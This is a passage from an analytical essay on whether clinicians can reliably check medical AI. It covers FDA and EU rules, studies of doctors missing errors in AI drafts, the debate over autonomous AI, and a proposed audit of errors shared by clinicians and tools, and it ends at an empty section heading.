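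Abaluck and colleagues tested how much the model's advice would improve with better information. They replaced the health worker's account of the patient's symptoms and examination with the physician's, kept the worker's diagnosis and plan, and ran the model again. Helpful recommendations on laboratory tests rose from 0.37 to 0.47 per patient, and unhelpful ones fell from 0.49 to 0.42. The model's advice on prescriptions hardly changed, and it still made more than one recommendation per patient that would have moved the plan away from the physician's.

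Incomplete records therefore seem to explain only part of the problem. The test may underestimate how much they explain, because physicians leave things out of their notes too. The test also gave the model the worker's diagnosis, and models often agree with a diagnosis they are given. A fuller test would give the model the physician's findings without anyone's conclusions and compare its plan with the worker's.

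## Rules that rely on clinicians to catch software errors

In Nairobi and Kano, a language model checked the clinician's plan. American and European rules mostly provide for the reverse, known as the clinician in the loop, in which a clinician must review the software's output before it affects care. In the United States, this can replace review by a regulator, because some software is exempt from regulation partly because a clinician can examine the basis for its advice.

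### The American test

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, and software that helps diagnose or treat disease can count as a device. In December 2016, Congress removed some decision support from that category with the 21st Century Cures Act. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance on the exemption, isn't binding, but it tells developers what to expect.

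According to FDA (2026), software is exempt only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not process medical images, or signals and patterns from equipment such as an electrocardiograph.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or treatment guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
4. Its purpose includes letting the professional "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

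Under the first criterion, breast-screening AI, polyp detectors and software that reads heart tracings remain regulated. The criterion can also lead to different classifications for tools that use nearly the same data. A single blood glucose result is medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern, so software that analyses the stream is a device.

FDA includes drug-interaction warnings, allergy warnings and reminders for preventive care among its examples of exempt software. The lead-testing reminder that stopped working in Boston was this kind of tool.

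The "independent" review in the fourth criterion is weaker than an independent check, because the clinician sees the recommendation before looking at the reasons for it. To support this review, FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language what data the software needs, how they built and tested it, and how well it performed in clinical studies. FDA also recommends that the software point out missing or unexpected patient data. A clinician who reads all this will understand the tool better but will not have made a separate diagnosis.

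The criterion also concerns what the developer intends the software to make possible, so a tool could apparently qualify even if most clinicians accept its advice without opening the explanation, though FDA says some developers may need to test usability.

A bigger gap is that nobody can review the basis for a warning that never appeared. FDA's definition of automation bias covers both errors of commission (following incorrect advice) and errors of omission (failing to act because no prompt appeared), but reviewing recommendations protects mainly against errors of commission. A doctor in Boston could have studied the reasons behind every alert that appeared and still not learned that the lead reminder had stopped.

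### What FDA changed in 2026

FDA revised its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026, then replaced the revision with the current text on 29 January. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that FDA published the first revision without asking for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size. The FDA commissioner, Marty Makary, said the January changes would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". But the law firm Covington, in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), sees no fundamental deregulation, because many earlier policies remain.

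According to National Law Review, FDA used to treat software for time-critical decisions as failing the third criterion, and the January revision moved most of that reasoning to the fourth. FDA still excludes such software from the exemption because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. FDA adds that automation bias increases when people must act urgently. It therefore does not intend to enforce device rules against software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it would regulate the same software if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours.

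Urgency is a reasonable warning sign but a poor measure of whether clinicians will check the software's advice. Some clinicians at Penda see five or six patients an hour, which leaves little time to read explanations even if none of the patients is an emergency. The prescribing students relied on the alerts even though they had no time limit.

FDA also now tolerates software that gives a single recommendation, as long as only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. In one of its examples, a tool that suggests a diagnosis from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory results may name just one disease when the alternatives are highly improbable. National Law Review notes that FDA had not explained how it would judge whether only one option is appropriate. That judgement matters because a clinician can agree with a single answer without having to choose between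 options, as a list would require. If the software wrongly rules out the alternatives, the clinician has to think of them unprompted.

### Europe's duty to stay aware

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, along with testing, documentation and risk management. According to *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, a briefing by the law firm Taylor Wessing, an AI medical device is high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it, as it does for most diagnostic and decision support software.

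The current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The developer must also enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe the Act's provision on automation bias is the first in EU law to name a cognitive bias. They welcome the attention to psychology but doubt it will achieve much, partly because the provision requires awareness of the bias but not a reduction in it. It also places the duty on the developer, although the bias occurs where people use the system and depends partly on their motivation and on how their workplace operates. A hospital must assign competent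 people to oversee the AI, but it has no matching duty to keep them aware of automation bias.

Enforcement will be difficult too. To prove that someone relied too much on a system, a regulator usually has to know what the right decision was, and for many decisions nobody does. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards now being written should refer to current research on how people work with AI.

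That research gives little reason to expect clinicians to catch many more errors just because they know the software can make them. The prescribing students had heard that the alerts could be wrong, and the doctors in Pakistan who saw planted errors had completed 20 hours of AI training.

Article 14 also sets a much stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. This resembles the double reading of mammograms, but the article requires no similar check for a diagnosis.

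None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. In July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments published as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It postponed the rules for AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms the new date from the final text.

Industry associations had wanted medical AI to be regulated only under medical-device law. The European Parliament had proposed a change in that direction, but Taylor Wessing reports that the final compromise rejected it. However, the European Commission gained the power to limit duties that duplicate device law, and it had already proposed in December 2025 applying the AI Act to medical devices only to a limited extent. If that proposal becomes law before August 2028, developers of medical AI may never have to follow Article 14 in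 its present form.

### Doctors who checked AI-drafted messages

Software that drafts replies to patients' messages is a good test of these rules because the doctor's review is often the last check before the patient reads the reply. More than 100 American health systems use AI to draft such replies, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

In 2025 Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care doctors from the Baltimore and Washington area to review 18 AI-drafted replies in a simulation. The doctors could edit each draft before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained serious errors:

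- One misspelled the name of a medicine.
- One gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination.
- One overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- One treated a child's symptoms as a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* reports that at least 13 of 20 doctors missed each of four errors in AI-generated draft replies to patients. On average, a doctor missed about two-thirds of the errors, and only one doctor corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts without any edits.

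At least 13 doctors missed each error and at most nine sent the draft unedited, so at least four must have edited each faulty draft without correcting the dangerous part. They may have softened the tone or added a detail. A hospital that treats edits as proof of careful review would count these messages as successes.

Even so, 90% of the doctors said afterwards that they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suspect that the 14 sound drafts made the doctors less vigilant. If so, a model with fewer errors might make each remaining one harder to catch.

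The study was small. Every doctor worked from drafts, so it can't show how many of these mistakes they would have made writing from scratch. Without a draft, a doctor would probably not have given the wrong vaccination advice but might still have missed the clot. The doctors also weren't treating real patients, and may have read less carefully than they would at work.

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (2026) found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In the real-world pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they used. They may be more careful with real patients than in the simulation, or the drafts may just have been too long or too generic to send. The simulation shows why the number of edits can't establish which explanation is right.

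Carefully editing AI drafts also uses up the time they are supposed to save. Researchers at Dartmouth analysed 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors, and compared AI-drafted replies with real ones. They concluded that doctors may spend longer editing a draft than writing the reply themselves (Dartmouth, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, 2026).

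The team also built a system that trains AI to match doctors' own style, which could save them an hour or two a day, according to Today's Hospitalist's *Writing patient messages with AI*. But this could also weaken review. Doctors must think about what the patient needs when they rewrite a clumsy draft, and they have less reason to do so when the draft already sounds right.

### The critics' case

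Several recent papers argue that health care should stop depending on clinicians to catch software errors. In *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) argue that human vigilance is unreliable, so tools must be designed to support it. Wachter is the doctor who investigated the UCSF overdose.

The FDA, the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians approve AI output. In *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) object that this moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. They argue that it asks people who are already short of time and attention to care for the patient while also detecting errors in a system whose workings they can't see. They also note that regulators treat diagnostic AI in radiology as a device but often don't regulate hospitals' own risk scores or general-purpose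 language models, so the clinician may be the only check on the least tested tools.

Price (2026) describes three layers of oversight in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, as summarised in The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*. The FDA and medical organisations set national standards, hospitals are supposed to test each tool locally, and clinicians have to check whatever the others have not. Small or poorly funded hospitals often can't do this testing, which leaves their clinicians with more to check. Price thinks most clinicians lack the knowledge to do so, and that better teaching will help only partly because automation bias and rushed schedules will remain.

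He gives the example of an algorithm that detected pneumonia on X-rays well at the hospital where its developers built it but failed at others. It had learned to use features of the original hospital's surroundings instead of signs of disease. An individual doctor would struggle to notice a fault like this. If a tool missed 5% of pneumonias at one hospital and 10% at another, a doctor who saw 20 cases a year would expect one miss at the first and two at the second, a difference too small to distinguish from bad luck. Across 2,000 cases, the misses would rise from 100 to 200, which a hospital that kept count would notice.

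Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, apply a similar argument to unequal treatment. A tool may work worst for people who belong to several disadvantaged groups, and a single reviewer will seldom see enough of them to recognise the pattern. Abulibdeh and colleagues also argue that constant human review is unrealistic in poorer countries, where clinicians have very many patients, and might even add to the risk.

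These different diagnoses lead to different remedies. In the short term, Price would give clinicians clear, limited tasks, with training and continued monitoring. For patient messages, instead of giving clinicians a general instruction to review the draft, a hospital might ask them only whether the patient needs to be seen today. That would direct their attention to the blood clot and the sick child, while software could compare medicine names with a standard list. In the longer term, Price would have regulators test whether some systems are safe enough to work without constant review. Abulibdeh and colleagues want AI to be one input in a clinical discussion, and want the affected communities to have the power to suspend harmful systems.

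The proposal for a narrower task seems the most promising of these for hospitals that keep clinicians in the loop, because it changes what people do instead of asking them to try harder. However, someone who looks only for urgent symptoms may overlook everything else. The proposal to treat AI as one voice in a discussion is harder to assess. If clinicians see the AI's opinion before forming their own, it may influence them as much as any other advice.

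### What review still adds

The best reason to keep clinicians involved in decisions is that they have information the software lacks. They may have examined the patient, remember how the last treatment went, or know that the family can't afford the recommended drug. Even Price describes adjusting for the particular situation as part of the clinician's role. Some of the Kenyan clinicians who set aside red alerts may have had such reasons.

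Review also gives the patient a person who can explain the decision and answer for it. Timothy Burdick, a doctor on the Dartmouth team, told Today's Hospitalist that he expects messages will always need physician oversight, however good AI becomes.

An unreliable check can still be worth having. Suppose doctors miss two-thirds of the serious errors in AI drafts, and two of every 100 messages they write themselves contain a serious error. Without review, AI drafts would have to be at least as good as the doctors' own messages to avoid making patients worse off. With review, three of every 100 drafts could contain a serious error, because doctors would correct one of the three. Review could therefore make up for a tool slightly worse than a doctor, but not for one that is much worse.

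The share of errors that reviewers catch depends greatly on the task. The pharmacists who checked pills against a photograph caught most of the AI's wrong approvals, while the prescribing students caught few of the errors that had no alert. It makes little sense for a rule to treat these two kinds of review as the same safeguard.

Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen set out what a clinician needs for review to work. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* lists their four conditions, which they want hospitals to plan for from the purchase of a system until its retirement. American and European rules cover them unevenly:

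| Condition | FDA's guidance on exempt software | Article 14 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the system | Plain-language account of data, methods and test results | Users can understand its limits and interpret its output |
| Time to assess the output | Excludes software for time-critical decisions | Not mentioned |
| Authority to challenge it | The clinician's own judgement should decide | Users can disregard or override the output |
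| Practical ability to intervene | The clinician makes the final decision | Users can stop the system |

The two texts cover time least well, and neither deals with an ordinary clinic that is too busy. Formal authority may not be enough either. The UCSF nurse could have withheld the tablets but didn't feel allowed to. The Penda clinicians who typed their notes after the patient had gone could no longer practically intervene.

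The four conditions are probably necessary, but the prescribing experiment suggests they aren't sufficient. The students more or less met all four, yet most still missed the error when no alert appeared. They had no reason to look for an error at that moment, and none of the four conditions provides one.

### Whether liability makes clinicians check

The threat of a lawsuit might seem to be that reason. Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe a specialist who examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If the specialist accepts the flag, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If the specialist overrides it, they must document and justify the decision, and may be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the nodule is cancer.

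This scenario describes a lopsided incentive, though it isn't evidence of what doctors actually do. A specialist who overrides 20 flags recommending a biopsy and is right 19 times has spared 19 people the procedure. Those patients are unlikely ever to know it, but the twentieth may sue. When the tool calls a suspicious nodule harmless, overriding it means ordering a biopsy, which is much easier to defend in court. Fear of liability should therefore lead doctors to follow false alarms but question false reassurance.

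Yet clinicians reportedly defer most when a machine labels a case as normal, the opposite of what this reasoning predicts. This is probably because liability influences people only after they notice a disagreement. A specialist who has already judged the nodule can weigh the legal risk of overriding the tool, but a doctor who skims a reassuring draft about a child's stomach bug notices no disagreement and so doesn't consider that risk.

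The experiments on accountability that Goddard reviewed had mixed results, and they don't establish how doctors respond to malpractice law.

Abulibdeh and colleagues propose moving liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools. A hospital that is liable for missed errors has a reason to give its staff time for review and to count the errors they miss, and a liable developer has a reason to prevent software errors. Clinicians might check less carefully if they no longer carried the legal risk. But if that risk mostly affects how they act on disagreements with the tool that they have already noticed, they might catch only slightly fewer errors, and a specialist who is confident that a nodule is harmless would find it easier to say so.

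## The argument for letting AI work without a clinician's check

Most critics of mandatory review want to give clinicians less to check or better ways to check it. Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla went further in August 2026. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay in the medical journal JAMA, they argue that at some tasks the clinician's check will soon do more harm than good. Their argument has three steps:

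1. AI working alone will outperform clinicians at some tasks.
2. At those tasks, clinicians who can overrule the AI will lower its performance.
3. Rules that require clinicians to review the AI at those tasks will therefore harm patients.

*When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) summarises the evidence that AI outperforms doctors. In one study, OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases. Twenty internal medicine doctors, who reviewed 302 of those cases, did so 15.9% of the time. In another study, which used 56 difficult cases, a Microsoft system's success rate was about four times that of doctors, at lower cost, but the doctors had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet.

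Emanuel and colleagues expect AI to be ready to work alone in "some, maybe many" kinds of clinical work by 2030. They acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulations, that language models can still behave unpredictably when testers try to trip them up, and that robots can't yet perform surgery or deliver babies. They also note that in a few recent studies doctors matched or beat AI, for example on cases with unusual features.

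Two of the four have money at stake. Vinod Khosla has invested in OpenAI and in Curai Health, a virtual primary care company that his son Neal runs. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* attacks the journal for publishing them. Prasad, in *JAMA essay argues that AI will be better than docs*, replies that most JAMA essays come from people who profit from what they recommend. These financial interests are a good reason to examine the evidence closely, but the main evidence that clinicians make AI's results worse comes from other researchers.

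### Whether people make a better AI worse

In the meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. They tested whether a person with AI did better than either did alone, a gain they call synergy. They measured it in standard deviations, where 0.2 usually counts as a small difference and 0.5 as a medium one.

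On average, the combination of person and AI did 0.23 worse than the better partner alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), although it did 0.64 better than the person alone. But when people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination beat the people by 0.74 but fell 0.54 short of the AI.

One set of experiments tested people on different tasks, using the same design and equally accurate AIs. People detected fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, less than the 73% the AI scored by itself. They classified pictures of birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with an AI that scored 73% by itself. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

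Most of those experiments predate the spread of language models, but newer ones show the same pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents search for and analyse studies of generative AI. Across 171 results that included the AI alone, humans and AI together did 0.35 worse than the better of the two alone. The agents may have made mistakes that went unnoticed, because the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

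Reviews of clinical studies give the essay less support. Liu and colleagues (2025) analysed 52 studies, and Emanuel and colleagues cite their finding that teams of clinicians and AI did not outperform AI alone. This doesn't mean the teams did worse. According to Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, clinicians with AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, and fewer than half of the teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone. HIFA's *Generative AI and the clinical encounter* quotes the review's finding that clinicians gained more when they saw the case and the AI's output together than when they judged the case first. One would expect this if the AI was often the stronger partner.

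Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found that clinicians with a language model did not always outperform the model alone, but called the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain. They also found that documentation improved in overall quality but had factual error rates of about 26% to 36%, which are high enough to be a reason to have someone check it.

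Some individual studies fit the essay better. In *RareLens* (2026), which tested a system for rare diseases, the AI alone got every step right in 21.3% of cases, doctors with its help in 10.0%, and doctors without it in 0.8%. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), doctors with AI help also scored below the leading models, partly because they left many of the AI's good recommendations out of their plans. But if they had added everything the AI recommended to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did and higher than the AI, so they evidently contributed something the AI lacked.

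Emanuel and colleagues blame the losses partly on deskilling and partly on algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a computer's advice even after hearing that it is more accurate. Algorithm aversion is the opposite of automation bias. A clinician who accepted all of the tool's advice would be as accurate as the tool, so the pair can be less accurate only if the clinician rejects some of it.

There are also reasons to think people could do better than they did in these experiments. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) points out that many participants in studies of medical reasoning had never used an advanced language model. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalyses the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and argues that its pessimistic result came from experiments that paid too little attention to human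 learning. Clinicians who never find out which of their overrides were mistakes, for example, have little chance to improve.

### When overriding the tool helps

Suppose a tool makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 900 right. A clinician who overrides a decision reverses it, which corrects a wrong answer but makes a right one wrong.

| The clinician's overrides | Tool was wrong | Tool was right | Correct decisions |
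|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| 100 at random | 10 | 90 | 820 |
| 100, mainly when the tool is wrong | 60 | 40 | 920 |

Random overrides reduce accuracy because nine in ten of the tool's answers are right, so nine in ten overrides replace a right answer with a wrong one. The clinician in the bottom row overrides the tool just as often, and is mistaken in 40 of those cases, but is still more accurate than the tool alone.

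Overrides produce a net gain only if they correct more answers than they spoil. With only two possible answers, this means the tool must be wrong in more than half of the cases the clinician overrides. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove that when the tool is the more accurate partner, this condition is necessary and sufficient for the pair to beat both the tool and the clinician. Their proof assumes that the clinician never changes an answer on which both agree. With more than two possible answers, an override can also replace one wrong answer with another, which leaves the number of correct answers unchanged.

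As tools improve, clinicians must be more selective for their overrides to catch more wrong answers than right ones. With a tool that is right 90% of the time, they must be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. At 99% they must be more than 99 times as likely, and at 99.9% more than 999 times. In Southwick's interview *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026), Emanuel uses the 99.9% figure and says that the better AI gets, the more likely it is that a doctor's correction will be a mistake. This follows from the arithmetic, provided that doctors don't become more selective about when to intervene.

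Campagner and colleagues counted overrides in seven clinical studies. In each, clinicians gave their own answer, saw the tool's, and then made a final decision. The last column, calculated from those counts, shows how often clinicians were right when they kept their own answer after the tool disagreed.

| Task | Clinicians alone | Tool alone | Clinicians with the tool | Overrides that were right |
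|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
| Heart tracings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
| Bowel videos, possible bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
| Small-bowel videos, inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Bowel videos, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| Spine X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |
| Bowel videos, growths | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |

In the top four rows, the tool was better than the clinicians, and their overrides made the results worse than the tool's alone. In the bottom three, the clinicians were at least as good as the tool, and the pair beat both. This is the pattern in the 2024 meta-analysis, but there are only seven studies here, and five used a simulated AI whose errors may not resemble a real one's. The two studies with real AI are both in the bottom three rows, and in them the pair improved most on the tool alone.

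Even the unsuccessful clinicians had some ability to tell when the tool was wrong. In the knee study they rejected about 66% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones, making them 3.3 times as likely to reject a wrong answer. Because the tool was right 80% of the time, they needed a ratio of just over four to break even, so they overrode it slightly too often. Overriding only when they were most confident might have turned the loss into a gain.

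Good and bad overrides are harder to count in routine care. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied a hospital system where AI looks for blood clots in the lungs. When radiologists diagnosed a clot that the AI had not flagged, the radiologist and the AI both found no clot in 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days. The radiologists may have been wrong more often than not, or treatment may have dissolved some of the clots before the follow-up scan. Patients who had another scan may also have differed from those who didn't.

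### Why a better average doesn't settle the policy

Requiring a clinician's review might still help patients even if AI alone has the best average score at a task, because a score that counts right answers treats every error alike. In the example of random overrides, suppose each of the 90 mistaken ones causes a needless test and each of the 10 good ones prevents a missed heart attack. The overrides cut accuracy from 90% to 82%, but patients are better off if a missed heart attack is more than nine times as bad as a needless test. A clinician can also cancel a test that would have found a heart attack. Researchers would have to count severe errors separately, for clinicians as well as for AI, to know which happens more often.

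The average also hides cases in which the tool is predictably weak. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 cases are ordinary and 100 are unusual, and that a tool is right in 95% of the ordinary cases and 60% of the unusual ones, while a clinician is right in 85% of the ordinary cases and 80% of the unusual ones. The tool alone gets 915 right and the clinician alone gets 845. If the tool handles the ordinary cases and the clinician handles the unusual ones, they get 935 right without checking each other's work.

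In more than 95% of the human-AI systems in the 2024 meta-analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. Only three experiments divided the task in advance. Their average gain was 0.22, but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87. In the 2026 update, experiments with some division of labour did better than those without, though the researchers warn that this doesn't show the division caused the better results.

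Pranav Rajpurkar, in whose study radiologists gave AI too little weight, proposes in *Third annual transplant AI symposium* that AI read the images it is confident about and clinicians read the rest, seeing the AI's opinion only when they are unsure. This would preserve the AI's advantage on cases where it is better. It would also remove every human check on errors the AI makes with confidence, so a hospital would need to know how common those errors are before dividing the work this way.

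People could also contribute without having the last word. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes research in which groups of several people and several AIs gave the most reliable answers, because people and AI made different mistakes. The research also used written cases, but it suggests that human judgement can still be useful once AI is better on average.

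### Who gathers the facts

Robert Wachter accepts much of the essay. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, Wachter (2026) publishes a reply by Emanuel and Baker-Butler that quotes him as agreeing that AI will often outperform people when given "a curated set of facts". He is concerned about how AI gets those facts when nobody has collected them in advance. He cites an Oxford study in which AI did much worse at diagnosis when laypeople described the case than when it received the written version.

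Emanuel and Baker-Butler object that the laypeople in that study were describing someone else's illness. One participant read that a patient had the worst headache of their life and told the AI about a "bad headache". They argue that a real patient would have reported the worst headache. The criticism is fair, but patients also leave out symptoms they think are unimportant, which a doctor in the room may notice.

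They also cite a study of 159 simulated consultations, in which doctors rated Google's AI system AMIE well above human doctors at taking a medical history. A more relevant study, by Zeltzer and colleagues, covered 461 real visits. An AI questioned patients in an online chat and recommended treatment. Doctors then saw the patients and could read the AI's recommendations, but reviewers rated the doctors' recommendations lower than the AI's.

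This is some of the best evidence for the essay because the AI collected its own facts from real patients. However, Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* lists the limits of what appears to be the same study. The patients had simple complaints, mostly respiratory or urinary, and the reviewers were not blinded. The AI's confidence was also too low to make a recommendation in 21% of cases, so a clinic that used it alone would have had no plan for those patients. The study seems to support dividing cases between the AI and doctors more than it supports removing doctors.

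Wachter also objects that people underestimate what doctors do besides diagnosing and choosing treatment. He compares them to doormen, who kept their jobs after automatic doors arrived because they also took in parcels and listened to complaints, as TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina* explains. Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that keeping a doorman doesn't kill anyone, whereas doctors make the wrong diagnosis in about 12 million cases a year. Both sides could be right, because a doctor could deliver bad news and help a patient weigh the options without having the power to overrule the AI's diagnosis.

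### What critics and medical organisations say

The most common criticism is that the evidence doesn't come from real care. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) concludes that studies in which AI matches or beats clinicians do not establish that it is safe or effective for real patients. Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, says that doing better on measurable steps, such as following guidelines, doesn't always lead to better health. In his example, the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, the tool improved treatment plans but did not clearly reduce treatment failure. However, that trial tested AI as an adviser, not working alone.

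Emanuel agrees that AI needs testing in real clinics and told Southwick that the lack of rules on regulation, liability and payment is an obstacle. Regulators want evidence before they allow AI to work alone, but researchers can't easily collect that evidence until regulators allow it. Researchers could instead have the AI make decisions that nobody acts on while clinicians treat the same patients as usual, and then compare its decisions with theirs. Abaluck and colleagues compared health workers with doctors in much the same way in Nigeria.

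The American Medical Association (AMA) prefers the term "augmented intelligence", to stress that AI should assist doctors. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios that "physicians have to be in the loop", though he added "as it is today" (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). The American College of Physicians says that AI should complement clinicians' decision-making, not replace it, according to Medical Economics.

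A framework that the AMA published with the Digital Medicine Society in August 2026 is more flexible. It makes doctors responsible for patients' trust, clinical judgement and the safe use of AI, but is not meant "to preserve every task physicians perform today", according to TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*. In UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), doctors Parsons and Rodman argue that clinicians must remain accountable for treatment decisions however accurate AI becomes, because AI can't accept risk or take responsibility for the outcome.

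These positions mostly concern responsibility rather than accuracy, the essay's main subject. A head of department is accountable for hundreds of decisions without reviewing each one. A doctor could similarly be accountable for an AI system by choosing it, setting its limits and monitoring its results. Accountability requires a check on each decision only if the check improves the decision, which the override studies are meant to test.

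### A task that software already performs

Insulin dosing already works somewhat like this. People with type 2 diabetes who start insulin need repeated dose changes until their blood sugar is under control. In a 2023 randomised trial cited by Emanuel and colleagues, a voice-based AI adjusted the dose for one group of patients, and doctors adjusted it in the usual way for another. The AI group reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for the other group.

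In 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, a system that gives insulin instructions to adults with type 2 diabetes. According to Hindustan Times, clinicians set the target and limits, and the software tells the patient what dose to take within those limits. It can also withhold advice or tell the patient to seek help. Like a public defibrillator, it acts without a clinician approving each decision.

No group in the trial had a doctor review the AI's doses, so the trial doesn't show that review would have made them worse. Much of the gain may have come from more frequent adjustments, since software can respond to new readings without an appointment. Requiring a doctor to approve each dose could have removed much of that speed, even if the doctor never made a mistake.

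Insulin dosing is also unusually well suited to automation. The software works from a numerical glucose reading, the next readings show whether the last change helped, and a clinician has capped the dose. Diagnosis is harder to automate safely because an error may go unnoticed for months, and a clinician can't set a safe limit on it in advance, as they can with a dose.

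## A proposal to measure which errors clinicians and software share

Whether clinicians should be able to overrule a tool depends on which cases each gets wrong, and average accuracy doesn't show this. A hospital may know that its doctors are right in 90% of cases and a tool in 92%, but not whether the tool would catch the doctors' mistakes or repeat them. In their October 2026 paper, Amoei and colleagues propose that, before adopting a language model, every hospital count both sets of errors on its own cases to find out.

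### How the audit works

For each case, a clinician records a diagnosis and a plan before seeing the model's output. The hospital gives the same information to the exact version of the model it plans to use, and reviewers score both answers against a standard chosen in advance. Every case then falls into one of four groups. The numbers below come from an invented example with 1,000 cases.

| Group | Cases | What it means for adopting the tool |
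|---|---|---|
| Both right | 845 | The tool can only confirm the clinician's answer |
| Only the clinician wrong | 80 | Errors the tool could help to correct |
| Only the tool wrong | 60 | Errors the tool could introduce |
| Both wrong | 15 | Errors that would probably survive both checks |

Amoei and colleagues want hospitals to set limits for these groups before they start, with a stricter limit on shared errors that could cause serious harm. If the shared errors cluster in one kind of case, the hospital can use the tool only for other kinds.

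In the example, the clinician is wrong in 95 of 1,000 cases and the tool in 75. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 9.5% × 7.5% = 0.71% of cases, or about seven. In the audit, both are wrong in 15, which is 2.1 times as many. Knight and Leveson made the same comparison with their 27 programs.

Some of that excess could be luck. The 95% confidence interval for the shared error rate is 0.9% to 2.5%, which is roughly the range of true rates that could plausibly produce 15 shared errors in 1,000 cases. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a tool if its shared error rate is more than 1.2 times what independence predicts, a limit of 0.86% here. The whole interval is above that limit, so this tool narrowly fails.

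Passing is much harder for a tool, because the whole interval must lie below the limit. With 1,000 cases, a tool passes only if the audit finds two or fewer shared errors, and even a pair with independent errors would average seven. Amoei and colleagues calculate that such a pair would pass 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Most of the smaller audits would be inconclusive, so the hospital would have to review more cases or restrict the tool's use.

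The limit also penalises very accurate tools. Suppose another tool is wrong in only 20 of the 1,000 cases, six of which the clinician also gets wrong. Independence predicts about two shared errors, so the overlap is three times the expected level and this tool also fails the limit. But it shares only six errors with the clinician instead of 15, and makes 14 errors of its own instead of 60, so a hospital choosing between the two should prefer it. The ratio is useful for testing whether errors are independent, but the number of errors matters more to patients.

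### Two tools with the same accuracy

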